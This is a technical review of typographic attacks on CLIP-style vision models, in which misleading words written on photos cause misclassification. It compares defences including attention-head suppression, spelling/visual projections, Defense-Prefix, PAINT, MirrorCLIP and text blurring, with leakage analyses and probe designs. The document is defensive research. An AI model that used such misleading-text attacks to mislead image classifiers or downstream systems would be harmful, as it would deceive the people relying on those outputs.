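The Clarity Score can also fail when images share words, because it relies on CLIP's measure of image similarity, which rises when the same word appears on both images. When Liu and colleagues added words from a set of only five to the scoring images, the correlation for ViT-H/14 dropped to zero. It recovered when they compared the same images with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. The score is therefore best computed on varied photographs or with a model that can't read.

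### Comparing with randomly chosen heads

Suppressing almost any part of a network changes its output, so a fair test needs a random control. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen using the Clarity Score. Suppressing the random sets changed accuracy on photos with added words by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model. Suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points.

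For ViT-bigG, though, the best random set gained 12.6 points, almost as much as the selected one. A more reliable difference is that little else depends on the selected heads. Suppressing the random sets lowered accuracy on clean photos by between 3.9 and 11.6 points on average, while suppressing the selected heads lowered it by at most 3.3.

### Acting only when a head responds strongly

That loss of 3.3 points was for ViT-bigG with the Clarity Score, and it arises because the method suppresses the same heads on every image, including images with no text. The conditional version first measures how strongly each selected head responds. The strength φ is the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token,

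φ(x) = ‖(Σₜ Aₜvₜ) W_O‖,

and a set of text-free photos supplies its usual mean μ and standard deviation σ. On a new image, the method suppresses the head only if

(φ(x) − μ)/σ > θ.

The extra computation is small because the encoder already calculates nearly all of this. The condition reduced ViT-bigG's accuracy loss on clean photos from 3.3 to 0.4 points. With the Clarity Score, the average loss across the five models was only 0.2 points, but accuracy on the 2022 set fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

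Liu and colleagues write that clean images rarely trigger the condition. This depends heavily on θ, which they tuned separately for each model and score. At θ = 1.5, about 7% of text-free images would exceed the threshold if the strengths followed a normal distribution. At 0.25, which they chose in four of the ten cases, the share would be about 40%. The rarity of the condition therefore can't explain the small losses in those four cases. More likely, the heads contribute little to recognising objects.

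### Models that keep the patch tokens

*Dyslexify* protects only the class token. Many models that answer questions about pictures also use the patch tokens, which may still contain the word. For such models, both papers by Liu and colleagues set a selected head's output to zero for every token.

The July version raised Gemma-3 12B's score only from 49.9% to 52.3% on the easiest attacked questions of RIO-Bench, a test that puts misleading text in pictures, and it hardly changed the scores of two InternVL3.5 models. In November, Liu and colleagues compared their selected heads in Gemma-3 12B with one random set of the same size. The random heads did equally well on the easy and medium questions and worse only on the hard ones. The evidence that a few specific heads handle written words is therefore good for CLIP's class token but much weaker for these larger models.

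### Removing directions instead of heads

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders to the 768-number vector that ViT-B/32 has built up by the end of its last layer, just before the map to the embedding, without separating it by attention head. They selected the features that responded more to photos with added words, plus any feature whose direction had a cosine above 0.2 with one of these. They then set all 495 selected features to zero, about 1% of the autoencoder's 49,152.

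Accuracy rose by 25 points on the 2022 photo set but fell by 0.7 points on ImageNet. The gains on RTA-100 and PAINT were smaller, at 6 and 4 points. Adding Defense-Prefix, which changes only the text side, raised accuracy on the 2022 set to 88%, compared with 83% for Defense-Prefix alone. The two methods evidently correct partly different errors.

The autoencoder subtracts a feature's direction only to the extent that the feature is active in a given image, and only a small share of the features are active at once. This differs from projecting out all 495 directions, which would leave only 273 of the 768 dimensions if the directions were independent.

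In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) test which connections between heads and MLPs a typographic attack depends on. They estimate the direction in which added text shifts the signal at each one, and subtract that direction where it is present. This made CLIP more resistant to such attacks.

### A few heads can fill the whole space

Even if only a few heads handle written words, their combined output could span the whole embedding space, so we can't assume it occupies a small subspace that could be projected away. In ViT-B, a single head can add vectors only within a 64-dimensional subspace, because its value vectors have 64 entries. But *Dyslexify* silences eight heads in this model, and together they could span 8 × 64 = 512 dimensions, the entire embedding space. In ViT-L, the 29 heads have a combined 1,856 dimensions, more than the embedding's 768. The heads'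 actual output may be far more concentrated than this.

(The same arithmetic makes one result from Gandelsman and colleagues less striking than it sounds. They found that 60 text directions per head were enough to keep ViT-L's accuracy at 72.77%. A head in that model can't use more than 64.)

Silencing heads can also separate signals that projection can't. One head may respond to the written word "dog" and another to a photographed dog, and both may add to the embedding along the same direction. Silencing the first head removes its contribution and keeps the other's. No matrix applied to the final embedding can do this, because the embedding contains only their sum. The success of these methods is therefore compatible with the overlap between written words and objects that Gjølbye and colleagues measured. Suppressing heads lowers accuracy on clean photos by around half a point, while the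 visual projection of Materzyńska and colleagues lowered it by 6.35 points. This difference would be expected if words and objects share directions, but it is only a hint because the models and test sets differ.

The heads don't handle writing exclusively, either. Liu and colleagues also computed the text attribution score with plain borders in place of the added text. In ViT-B/16, the ranking from borders predicted the measured effect of suppressing each head almost as well as the ranking from real words, with a correlation of about 0.55 compared with 0.57. Some of the supposed reading heads in this model may therefore respond to borders in general. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) describes a clearer case in Qwen3-VL, a larger model that answers questions about images. The heads most responsible for transcribing text attended to a cartoon's subtitle when the model was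 prompted for the text, and to the mouse in the picture when it was prompted for the animal. CLIP's image encoder receives no prompt, so its heads can't switch tasks in this way, but the example shows that a head involved in reading can also do other things.

After the July intervention, ViT-L still gave the written word as its answer for 31% of the 2022 photos, down from 48%.

These methods produce only a visual part, but the sum over heads might also yield a spelling part. One could add up the selected heads' direct contributions to the embedding and compare the result with the text vectors of candidate words. This is fairly straightforward for heads in the last layer, but earlier heads also affect the embedding through later layers, and their direct contributions don't include that effect.

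One could test whether a linear split would achieve the same result by computing the embeddings of many labelled photos with and without the selected heads, then applying PCA to the differences. If a few dozen dimensions contain most of the variation, and plain photos vary little along them, a fixed projection should work about as well as silencing the heads. If the differences spread over hundreds of dimensions, or lie along directions that distinguish one object from another, then CLIP separates words from objects inside the encoder but not in the embedding. No one seems to have published this measurement.

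## Measuring what leaks between the two parts

Materzyńska and colleagues conclude that their projections "cleanly separate" CLIP's spelling from its processing of natural images. A split could do this well in one respect and badly in another. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from language models, distinguishes four requirements. For written words they would be:

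- erasure: the visual part contains no information about the written word;
- encapsulation: the spelling part contains all of that information;
- containment: the spelling part contains nothing else;
- stability: the visual part keeps everything else.

Leakage is a failure of erasure or containment.

### Six tasks and three embeddings

The table gives the validation scores of the two final projections in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for real words and the second for nonsense strings. Each matching task in the last four rows has 20,258 candidates, so guessing would succeed 0.005% of the time.

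| Task | Guessing | CLIP | Spelling projection | Visual projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photo to class label | 0.1 | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| Labelled photo to class label | 0.1 | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
| Labelled photo to plain photo | 0.005 | 89.97 / 89.53 | 1.21 / 0.98 | 97.84 / 98.42 |
| Word image to string | 0.005 | 76.27 / 61.88 | 91.89 / 88.15 | 1.39 / 0.09 |
| Labelled photo to string | 0.005 | 62.57 / 48.52 | 90.30 / 84.77 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
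| Labelled photo to word image | 0.005 | 98.87 / 95.64 | 99.55 / 99.10 | 9.14 / 1.98 |

The spelling projection does better than CLIP on every reading task, and its object accuracy is only about twice chance. The visual projection does far worse than CLIP on the reading tasks, but two of its scores for real words are still over 1%, which is high given the number of candidates.

### Written words in the visual part

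After the visual projection, a labelled photo is still matched to the image of its own word 9.14% of the time, about 1,850 times the chance rate. For nonsense strings, the rate is 1.98%, about 400 times chance.

Such multiples depend on the length of the list, so it helps to convert them into leads measured in standard deviations. Suppose a photo's similarities to the wrong word images follow a normal distribution, and that its similarity to the right one varies just as much around a higher mean. The right word would then need an average lead of about 2.6 standard deviations to come first 9.14% of the time among 20,258 candidates. In a list of 100 words, the same lead would put it first a little over half the time, and a nonsense string, with a lead of 1.9, would come first nearly 30% of the time.

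This estimate is rough and probably low for real words, because the long list contains many lookalikes that a random list of 100 would not. People usually give CLIP short lists, and with those the leak could be considerable.

The same labelled photos match the right *typed* word only 0.18% of the time. Some of the writing is still there, because the photos match the right word image about fifty times as often. The typed words also pass through the visual projection, which probably strips most of their spelling and leaves little to match. When Materzyńska and colleagues trained with all six losses, word images matched their typed words only 0.07% of the time, but labelled photos still matched their word images 10.45% of the time. The most successful test therefore sets a minimum for the leak, even if other tests fail.

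### Whether word meaning explains the difference

Nonsense strings have no meaning, so their 1.98% accuracy, which is 400 times that of guessing, presumably comes from the look of the letters. Length alone can't account for it, because the strings have eight possible lengths and knowing each one's length would make guessing only eight times as accurate. Knowing the first letter as well would still make it only about 200 times as accurate.

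Real words do almost five times as well as nonsense, and their meaning is an obvious possible explanation. Gjølbye and colleagues measured an overlap between written names and photographs, so the embeddings of a photo with "ladder" written on it and an image of the word "ladder" could share some information about how a ladder looks, which the visual projection has to keep.

However, real words already have an advantage in the full embedding, where they score 98.87% and nonsense scores 95.64%. On the scale used above, those scores correspond to leads of 6.4 and 5.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 and 1.9 in the visual part. The gap between real words and nonsense hardly changes, from about 0.6 to 0.75, though the conversion is less reliable for scores so close to 100%. The projection seems to weaken both kinds of writing by similar amounts, which would be unexpected if it removed spelling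 and spared meaning.

Short random strings also resemble each other more than real words do, and they are less familiar to CLIP. The parts of the encoder that transmit writing don't seem to depend on whether it is readable. When Liu and colleagues scored attention heads with scrambled letter shapes instead of real words, the ranking of the heads was almost the same in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.978) and less similar in ViT-H/14 (0.794).

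The wrong answers would be more informative than the scores. Gjølbye and colleagues built 150 triplets, each with a word, a synonym and an unrelated word one letter away, such as "torch", "flashlight" and "touch". One could write "torch" on photographs, apply the visual projection, and compare the results with images of the other two words. If the projection preserves meaning, similarity to "flashlight" should increase relative to "touch", compared with the full embedding.

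It would also help to replace the random strings with invented words that have ordinary letter patterns, and to compare names of visible things with abstract words of similar length and frequency. No one appears to have published these comparisons for the 2022 projections. Meaning probably contributes to the 9.14%, but the nonsense result shows that some information about letter shapes leaks too.

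### Visual information in both parts

The object scores suggest that the leakage is mostly one-way. The spelling part has lost nearly all the information that links a photograph to its category name, while the visual part still contains usable information about words.

But the object test compares photographs with class labels, and the spelling projection reduces those labels largely to their letters. Matching a photo with a word on it to the same photo without the word is a fairer counterpart to the 9.14%, because it compares two images. The spelling part scores 1.21% on this test, about 245 times the guessing rate. That corresponds to a lead of 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for real words in the visual part. The asymmetry remains, but it is much smaller than in the object test.

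The 1.21% doesn't have to come from objects either. Two copies of a photo also share colours and layout, and some ImageNet photos contain writing, such as watermarks. The spelling part *should* preserve that writing, so a match based on it would not count as leakage. Repeating the test on photos in which software detects no text would separate these explanations.

The visual part also partly fails the stability requirement, because it loses 6.35 points on plain photos. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* points out that if the embedding represents a concept nonlinearly, an orthogonal projection may have to remove extra dimensions that also carry other information.

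An orthogonal projection can distort the vectors more than is needed to hide the word. *LEACE* gives an example with two coordinates. The first, X₁, is +1 or −1 depending on the photo. The second is X₂ = X₁ + Z, where Z is +1 or −1 depending on the word. The best orthogonal projection for hiding the word sets X₂ to zero, a mean squared change of 2. An oblique projection replaces X₂ with X₁, which hides the word just as well with a mean squared change of 1. Both projections keep X₁, so neither loses information about the photo, but the smaller distortion matters for a model that compares vectors by their cosines.

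### Generating images from each part

Materzyńska and colleagues also tested the projections with VQGAN, a neural network that turns a grid of codes into a picture. This test does not need a list of candidate answers. For each projection W, they started from random codes and adjusted them to increase the cosine between the picture's CLIP embedding and that of a text prompt, with W applied to both. If the projected embeddings still contain information about lettering, the optimisation can raise the cosine by drawing letters.

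The experiment generated pictures from 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings, then ran text-recognition software on them. A picture counted as containing text if a detected word covered more than 10% of the picture's area and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The share of pictures containing text was 25.43 percentage points higher with the spelling projection than with CLIP, and 54.92 points higher than with the visual projection. The reported rate for the visual projection was close to 0%, so the rates were presumably about 55% for the spelling projection and 30% for CLIP.

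The gaps were wider for real words than for nonsense. Materzyńska and colleagues attribute this to there being nothing to draw except the letters for a prompt like "vfnpcd". For real words, pictures made with the visual projection showed the concept without the letters. For nonsense prompts, the pictures still contained letter-like texture, which the researchers describe as looking more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. They acknowledge that the visual projection can't avoid text altogether and that the spelling projection doesn't guarantee correct spelling.

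The detection rule would miss most of that texture, because it requires letters from the prompt. It could also count accidental matches. For a five-letter prompt with no repeated letters, a random five-letter detection would share at least two letters with the prompt nearly a quarter of the time if position doesn't matter, but about 1% of the time if it does. The published description doesn't specify whether position matters. Accidental matches are unlikely to explain the 55-point gap, but they make the individual rates less certain.

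The texture suggests a kind of leakage that the matching tasks can't detect. Those tasks test whether an embedding captures *which* word a picture contains. An embedding could lose that information and still indicate that the picture contains writing, which would be enough for the generator to add letter-like marks.

A low rate of detected text also doesn't show on its own that the visual projection preserves the subject of the prompt. When Materzyńska and colleagues trained this projection without the orthogonality penalty, the generated pictures collapsed into a single red pattern, with no words and nothing else from the prompt. For the spelling projection, training with the penalty produced 17.5% more text detections than training without it. The researchers didn't measure how often the visual projection's pictures show the right subject, so the evidence that it preserves the subject consists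 of sample images.

### Why a low matching score does not prove removal

Matching by cosine is a linear classifier whose weights are not trained for the task. It chooses the k for which uₖ · Wv is largest, where u₁, …, u_N are the projected vectors of the candidate words, rescaled to length 1. A linear probe works the same way but with trained weights. With enough training data, the probe should do at least as well as matching on the same list of words, and it may do far better.

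Suppose a photo's projected vector is (0.9, 0.1) or (−0.9, 0.1) if "dog" is written on it, and (0.9, −0.1) or (−0.9, −0.1) if "cat" is. The first coordinate depends only on the photo, and the second only on the word. Let the candidate vectors be (0.6, 0.1) for "dog" and (−0.6, −0.1) for "cat". For a photo with "dog" written on it, the dot product with the "dog" candidate is 0.54 + 0.01 or −0.54 + 0.01, and the dot product with the "cat" candidate is the negative of that. The first coordinate decides the match because its term is much larger, so matching is right half the time, no better than guessing. A probe that uses only the second coordinate is right every time.

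This is a particular concern for the visual projection because its training losses consist of cosines. One loss in the final version pushes labelled photos away from their word images, and the 9.14% comes from the same comparison. A low score shows that the training worked on new examples, but other traces of the word may remain. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, distinguishes methods that target linearly readable information from methods that also target nonlinear information, but the visual projection does not directly target either kind.

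Wang and colleagues' MirrorCLIP is an example. On three sets of photographs with real misleading labels, CLIP identified the written word 36.38% of the time from the ordinary embedding but only 0.57% of the time from the mirrored image. Guessing would probably do better than 0.57%, since RTA-100, one of the sets, has only 100 categories. CLIP probably scores so low because the object's own name is among the candidates and is usually chosen. The score would therefore be low whether the word had disappeared or regularly came second, and no one seems to have tested whether a trained classifier could read the mirrored letters from the embedding.

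The same problem affects MirrorCLIP's final outputs. Its visual part identifies 5.29% of the written words. Its textual part identifies 3.53% of the objects in ten ordinary datasets, where guessing would average about 2%. These scores are low, but Wang and colleagues say their method "cannot fully separate" the two kinds of feature.

Even matching can show that a model still recognizes many written words after selected attention heads are suppressed. Hufe and colleagues tested their models on cropped photographs of words, each with a short list of possible answers. Silencing the selected heads reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0%, but ViT-H's only from 63.5% to 51.3%. They did not train a new probe after silencing the heads.

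A linear probe can miss information too. Suppose "dog" moves an embedding to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the photo, and "cat" moves it to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both words have the same average position, so the theorem in *LEACE* implies that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", so a small neural network could learn to tell them apart. This can happen in practice. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a study of how language models store spelling, used nonlinear probes to look for letters in token embeddings because a linear classifier could not extract them.

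Separate linear probes for each kind of photo would also succeed in the "dog" and "cat" example. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses such probes, along with a nonlinear one, to check for leakage that the usual linear probe misses.

### A probe for the projected embeddings

Materzyńska and colleagues report no probe trained on the projected embeddings, and no one else seems to have published one. For the unmodified embedding there is a useful reference point, since the linear probes of Hufe and colleagues could tell 100 written names apart with over 99% accuracy at CLIP's last layer. A test of the visual projection could proceed as follows:

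1. Write randomly chosen words on photographs in varied fonts, colours and positions. Make a second copy of each photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the word, as Gjølbye and colleagues did.
2. Compute the CLIP embeddings and apply the visual projection, after making its rows exactly orthonormal.
3. Train one linear probe to identify the word among 100 candidates and another to distinguish words from scrambled patches.
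4. Train further probes to identify the letter at each position, and test them on words that did not appear in training. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* uses this design for the first five letters.
5. Repeat these steps with a small neural network as the probe, and with separate linear probes for each object category.
6. Run every probe on the full embedding and on a random 256-dimensional projection as well, and once with shuffled labels.

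The test photographs should be new, and some should contain fonts the probe has not seen. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish ordinary ImageNet-100 photos from copies with added words, and it separated the two sets perfectly. But it classified many photos with real writing as text-free, so it had learned to recognise how the researchers added the words. A probe with the same flaw would overstate how much a projection leaks about writing in general.

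The random projection is the most important control. It keeps, on average, half the squared length of any direction, so a probe could probably still recover most words from it. If probes scored just as high on the visual part, training would have hidden the words from cosine matching without removing them. The evidence for erasure would be much stronger if every probe fell to chance, including the nonlinear and within-category ones.

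The 100-word probe is unlikely to score as low as guessing. Judging from the 9.14%, even untrained matching would probably identify about half of 100 real words, and a trained probe should do at least as well. It is unknown how close the probe would come to the full embedding's 99%.

The number of dimensions kept probably affects leakage too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), whose experiments include removing gender from word embeddings, found that a removed concept became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions. The visual projection keeps 256 of 512, so the probes would be worth repeating on versions that keep 128 and 64.

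The reverse test, for the spelling projection, would measure how well a probe can identify the object in the photo from the 64 remaining numbers, with a random 64-dimensional projection for comparison.

The difference between matching and probing matters more for some uses of the embeddings than for others. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares the embeddings with fixed text vectors, so leakage that only a trained probe can find does little harm. But a new classifier trained on the visual part is in effect a probe. If the words in the training photos are associated with the categories, the classifier may learn to use any information about the writing that the projection left behind.

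## Choosing a part for recognition, reading or image generation

The best choice depends on the task, and for some common tasks it isn't a projection. Sorting photographs by category can work even if the visual part keeps traces of writing, as long as the right category still scores highest. Searching for photos that contain a certain word requires the spelling part, and generating images requires a vector that the generator can turn back into a picture.

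### Objects with misleading labels

The best result for the visual projection comes from Materzyńska and colleagues' own photographs of objects with misleading labels. CLIP recognises the object in 49.4% of them without the projection and 77.2% with it. The projection therefore works for words on real paper, although its training used only words added by software.

Materzyńska and colleagues give the size of this photo set as 180 images of 20 objects with 8 misleading labels, while Azuma and Matsui count 171 images in 19 categories. Both totals fit a layout of nine photos per object, one without a label and one with each of the eight labels, so Azuma and Matsui probably left one object out. The November results of Liu and colleagues fit a set of 160 photos, which would be the labelled ones alone.

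In this layout, 20 of the 180 photos contain no attack. The published percentages correspond to 89 and 139 correct answers. If both models recognised all 20 unlabelled objects, their scores on the labelled ones would be 43.1% and 74.4%, a slightly larger gain than the published one.

CLIP's own score on these photos also varies between papers. With ViT-B/32, it is 49.4% in the original paper, 45.56% in the MirrorCLIP paper and 43.27% in Azuma and Matsui's, so a difference of a few points between methods from different papers is weak evidence that one is better.

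### The cost on ordinary photographs

Azuma and Matsui applied the released visual projection to ViT-B/32's image and text vectors and tested it on ten standard datasets, with and without a wrong category name on each image. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | CLIP, ordinary | Projection, ordinary | CLIP, words added | Projection, words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.02 | 54.38 | 39.10 | 44.91 |
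| Caltech101 (mostly everyday objects) | 88.64 | 80.53 | 63.97 | 74.73 |
| Pets | 87.35 | 75.01 | 58.95 | 63.61 |
| Cars | 58.72 | 40.33 | 21.02 | 15.79 |
| Flowers | 66.32 | 51.86 | 31.32 | 34.95 |
| Food101 | 84.14 | 55.01 | 56.27 | 43.41 |
| Aircraft | 18.99 | 13.23 | 10.83 | 8.28 |
| Textures | 44.57 | 36.28 | 25.53 | 33.03 |
| Scenes | 61.74 | 51.06 | 34.02 | 39.52 |
| Satellite photos | 42.98 | 37.32 | 4.86 | 16.22 |
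| Average | 61.55 | 49.50 | 34.59 | 37.44 |

The projection lowers accuracy by 12 points on ordinary images and raises it by less than 3 points on images with misleading words. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 80% of the images contain such words. On food, cars and aircraft, it does worse than unprotected CLIP even when every image contains them.

The projection is less affected than CLIP by the writing in those three datasets. Adding words to the Food101 photos lowers its accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 27.9 for CLIP. But its accuracy on ordinary food photos is so low that it still scores below CLIP when words are added.

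In the MirrorCLIP paper, Wang and colleagues report the same figures for the projection, to the second decimal place, on all ten datasets. They almost certainly copied the figures, so the evidence for this loss comes from only one test.

The large gain on the 2022 photos looks like an exception beside these results. The projection improves on CLIP by only 5 points on PAINT and 10 on RTA-100, the two other collections of real attack photos. The 2022 photos show 20 everyday objects and the test uses a short list of names, so a vector with less visual detail can still be enough to identify the right one.

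### Whether the ImageNet labels are to blame

The projection was trained on photos and category names from ImageNet. Accuracy drops by 7.6 points on ImageNet and 8.1 on Caltech101, but by much more on dishes and car models, few of which are ImageNet categories. Training may have kept the directions that separate ImageNet's categories and dropped those that separate ravioli from gnocchi.

Training on ImageNet doesn't have to do this much damage. Azuma and Matsui trained Defense-Prefix, their extra token before the category names, on only 100 ImageNet categories, and it lowers average accuracy on ordinary images by just 0.6 points. Their training includes an identity loss, which penalises changes in how CLIP classifies ordinary photos. Without it, average accuracy falls by about 6 points, but accuracy on Food101 and ImageNet falls almost equally, so narrow training alone does not reproduce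 the pattern in the table.

An ablation by Materzyńska and colleagues suggests that the projection instead loses accuracy when it isn't trained on a dataset's category names. The version trained with L₁ alone, which uses no category names, lost 27% of CLIP's correct answers on ImageNet. The final version, which also trains on ImageNet's names, lost only 11%. On Food101, Cars and Aircraft, the final version lost 30% to 35%, similar to the L₁-only version's loss on ImageNet.

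So the projection probably discards detail about all kinds of objects, and the ImageNet names restore some of it for the categories they cover. In that case, the labels explain why the loss is uneven, but not the loss itself. The satellite photos fit this account less well, because the projection loses only 13% of the correct answers on them even though they resemble nothing in ImageNet. The wording of the prompts can't explain much, since Cars used the same "a photo of a" template as ImageNet.

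Running the L₁ version on Food101 would be a direct test. Training a linear classifier on the projected food photos would also help. The projection changes both the photos and the category names, so a high score from the classifier would mean that the photos still contain the detail but fail to match their names.

### Comparing the defences

Besides Defense-Prefix, one other alternative requires training. PAINT, a method by Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) that shares its name with their photo collection, fine-tunes the image encoder on photos with misleading words and then mixes the old and new weights:

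θ = (1 − α)θ_original + αθ_fine-tuned.

Azuma and Matsui set α to 0.35. A larger α would move the encoder further from the original, giving more protection but probably damaging its other abilities more.

The table compares these methods with the visual projection and MirrorCLIP, all on ViT-B/32. The first two columns are averages over the ten datasets.

| Method | Ordinary images | Words added | 2022 photos | PAINT photos | RTA-100 |
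|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55 | 34.59 | 43.27 | 50.00 | 47.20 |
| Visual projection | 49.50 | 37.44 | 77.78 | 55.45 | 57.60 |
| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 53.22 | 58.18 | 53.60 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 71.93 | 63.64 | 58.00 |
| MirrorCLIP, columns corrected | 61.95 | 50.09 | 73.89 | 67.27 | 64.90 |

Wang and colleagues must have swapped two of the MirrorCLIP figures in their table, which gives 67.27% for the 2022 photos and 73.89% for the PAINT photos. 67.27% is 74 correct answers out of the 110 PAINT photos, and 73.89% is 133 out of the 180 photos from 2022. Neither percentage is possible with the other total. Their row for the mirrored embedding alone contains the same swap, and a table for a ResNet version of CLIP has all three photo sets in the wrong order. The averages across photo sets are unaffected, but anyone who copies the printed figures will rank MirrorCLIP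 below Defense-Prefix on the 2022 photos when it belongs slightly above.

Even the corrected row isn't an exact comparison, because it covers 180 of the 2022 photos and the other rows cover 171. The lead over Defense-Prefix on the PAINT photos is four photos. The lead on RTA-100 is better evidence because that set has 1,000 photos.

MirrorCLIP has the best average on both ordinary and attacked images, and it requires no training. PAINT does almost as well on words added by software but improves much less on real photos. Azuma and Matsui conclude that Defense-Prefix handles changes in the appearance of text better than PAINT does. PAINT and Defense-Prefix were trained on the same kind of synthetic lettering, so adjusting the image encoder seems to make the defence depend more on that lettering than adjusting the category names does.

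The methods also differ in what they need at the time of use:

- MirrorCLIP runs the image encoder twice and needs the original picture.
- PAINT changes the encoder, so the user has to embed every image again.
- The visual projection needs only a matrix multiplication, which also works on stored embeddings whose pictures no longer exist.
- Defense-Prefix leaves stored image embeddings as they are and changes only the text side.

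For an archive of stored embeddings, Defense-Prefix is usually the better choice because it loses only 0.6 points on ordinary images, while the projection loses 12. The projection makes sense for a short list of everyday objects when most pictures contain misleading text.

Defense-Prefix also helps with object detection. Azuma and Matsui tested it with RegionCLIP, a detector whose image encoder started out as CLIP's, on photos with misleading words inside the objects' boxes. Average precision on COCO, a standard detection dataset, rose from 25.0 to 41.0 when the detector received the correct boxes, but only from 11.0 to 14.4 when it had to find them itself. Accuracy on ordinary photos hardly changed in either case.

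### Larger CLIP models

The comparison above covers only a small CLIP model, and the ranking may not hold for larger ones. Liu and colleagues tested Defense-Prefix on five OpenCLIP models in July 2026. On the 2022 photos, it raised accuracy by 32 points for ViT-B/16 but by less than 2 points for the two largest models, ViT-G and ViT-bigG. On RTA-100, it still raised accuracy by 7 or 8 points for those two models.

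Suppressing attention heads with the text attribution score brought ViT-G to 81.7% on the 2022 photos and ViT-bigG to 72.8%, compared with 60.0% and 50.0% for Defense-Prefix. It also did better on realistic text that an image-editing model had drawn into ImageNet photos. In the November version of that test, average accuracy over the five models was 57.7% without a defence, 70.1% with Defense-Prefix and 76.7% with head suppression.

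No one seems to have trained the visual projection for these models or tested MirrorCLIP on them. Wang and colleagues did test it on a ResNet version of CLIP, where it raised average accuracy on attacked images from 23.62% to 48.51%.

The gains are small so far for models that answer questions about pictures. In the July tests, the largest average improvements were under two percentage points. Qwen3-VL 8B's score on attacked questions, for example, rose from 70.11% to 71.69%.

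### Blurring the text first

A simpler defence makes any text in the picture illegible before CLIP processes it. Hufe and colleagues compared this with *Dyslexify*, their method of silencing attention heads. They used PaddleOCR, a text detector, to find each piece of writing and applied a strong Gaussian blur to that region, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

| Attacked ImageNet-100 | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-G | ViT-bigG |
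|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.94 | 51.90 | 54.08 | 46.70 | 61.90 |
| *Dyslexify* | 66.84 | 72.22 | 75.34 | 68.76 | 78.64 |
| Blurring | 68.52 | 75.12 | 79.98 | 79.56 | 80.84 |
| Both | 67.86 | 74.30 | 80.00 | 78.48 | 80.52 |

Blurring beats *Dyslexify* on all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and changes accuracy on ordinary photos by less than 0.3 points. Accuracy with blurring is still 4 to 6 points lower than on the original photos. The words and the blur still hide part of the object, and silencing heads as well doesn't improve accuracy further, which suggests that the remaining errors have little to do with reading.

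Hufe and colleagues point out that the detector has to run on every image, while *Dyslexify* changes the model once and adds no computation afterwards.

The main limitation of this comparison is that software added the words in three common fonts, which a text detector should find easily. The published blurring results also don't cover the three collections of real attack photos. If the detector misses a scrawled note, CLIP receives the misleading word unblurred. For clearly printed text, though, blurring is the strongest defence in this comparison. It also removes the word from the patch tokens, so it may suit question-answering models better than silencing heads does.

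### Reading the words

When the task is reading, the object in the picture is the distraction. Wang and colleagues tested whether MirrorCLIP's textual part could identify the category name written on each image, using the template "text of {}". The figures are percentages for ViT-B/32.

| Images | CLIP | MirrorCLIP, textual part |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, words added | 30.67 | 64.06 |
| Flowers, words added | 61.60 | 81.22 |
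| Food101, words added | 34.48 | 80.91 |
| 2022 photos | 26.11 | 72.78 |
| PAINT photos | 42.73 | 75.45 |
| RTA-100 | 40.30 | 69.30 |
| Average | 39.32 | 73.95 |

With the ResNet version, the average rose from 57.92% to 92.74%, so the choice of encoder can matter about as much as the choice of method.

The spelling projection's 90.30% on labelled photos is higher than MirrorCLIP's scores with ViT-B/32, but it comes from a different test, with over 20,000 candidate words. Full CLIP scores twice as high on that list as on ImageNet's 1,000 names, despite the extra candidates. This is partly because the ImageNet list always includes the name of the object in the photo, which CLIP can choose instead of the written word, whereas the longer list includes it only by chance. Differences in lettering may also contribute.

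No published test compares the spelling projection with MirrorCLIP's textual part on the same images. For someone who can train a matrix, the spelling projection is probably the better choice for finding a known word in a photograph, although it hardly improves on CLIP when the picture is a tight crop of the word. MirrorCLIP's textual part is a good substitute that needs no training. Both can only choose from a list of candidates, so transcribing unknown text still requires text-recognition software.

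Silencing heads has the opposite effect. Hufe and colleagues measured the loss on IIIT5K, a set of cropped photographs of words, using both a short and a longer list of possible answers.

| Model | Short list, before → after | Longer list, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5 → 25.0 | 29.2 → 11.4 |
| ViT-L | 65.8 → 35.5 | 35.8 → 15.3 |
| ViT-H | 63.5 → 51.3 | 35.0 → 26.4 |
| ViT-G | 65.1 → 51.4 | 37.3 → 27.3 |
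| ViT-bigG | 74.8 → 54.5 | 45.1 → 29.4 |

The loss ranges from about 8 to 30 points, and it poorly predicts how much protection a model gains. ViT-L loses 30 points on the short list and gains only 10 on the 2022 attack photos, while ViT-H loses 12 and gains 27. Hufe and colleagues advise against using these models where text recognition is useful. A system that needs both abilities could use the original encoder for reading and the altered one for objects, but it would have to run both.

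### Making variations of an image

Stable unCLIP generates a new picture to match a CLIP image embedding. Misleading words in an image affect it as they affect a classifier. When Wang and colleagues gave it the embedding of an apple labelled "earphones", it produced the Apple company logo with meaningless text. Given a cat labelled "dog", it produced a mixture of the two animals.

The generator drew an apple or a cat with no stray lettering when it was given MirrorCLIP's visual part instead of the full embedding. It filled the picture with text when given the textual part. Wang and colleagues also tried pictures with only visual content or only text. For a picture without text, the visual part produced related images and the textual part produced meaningless characters.

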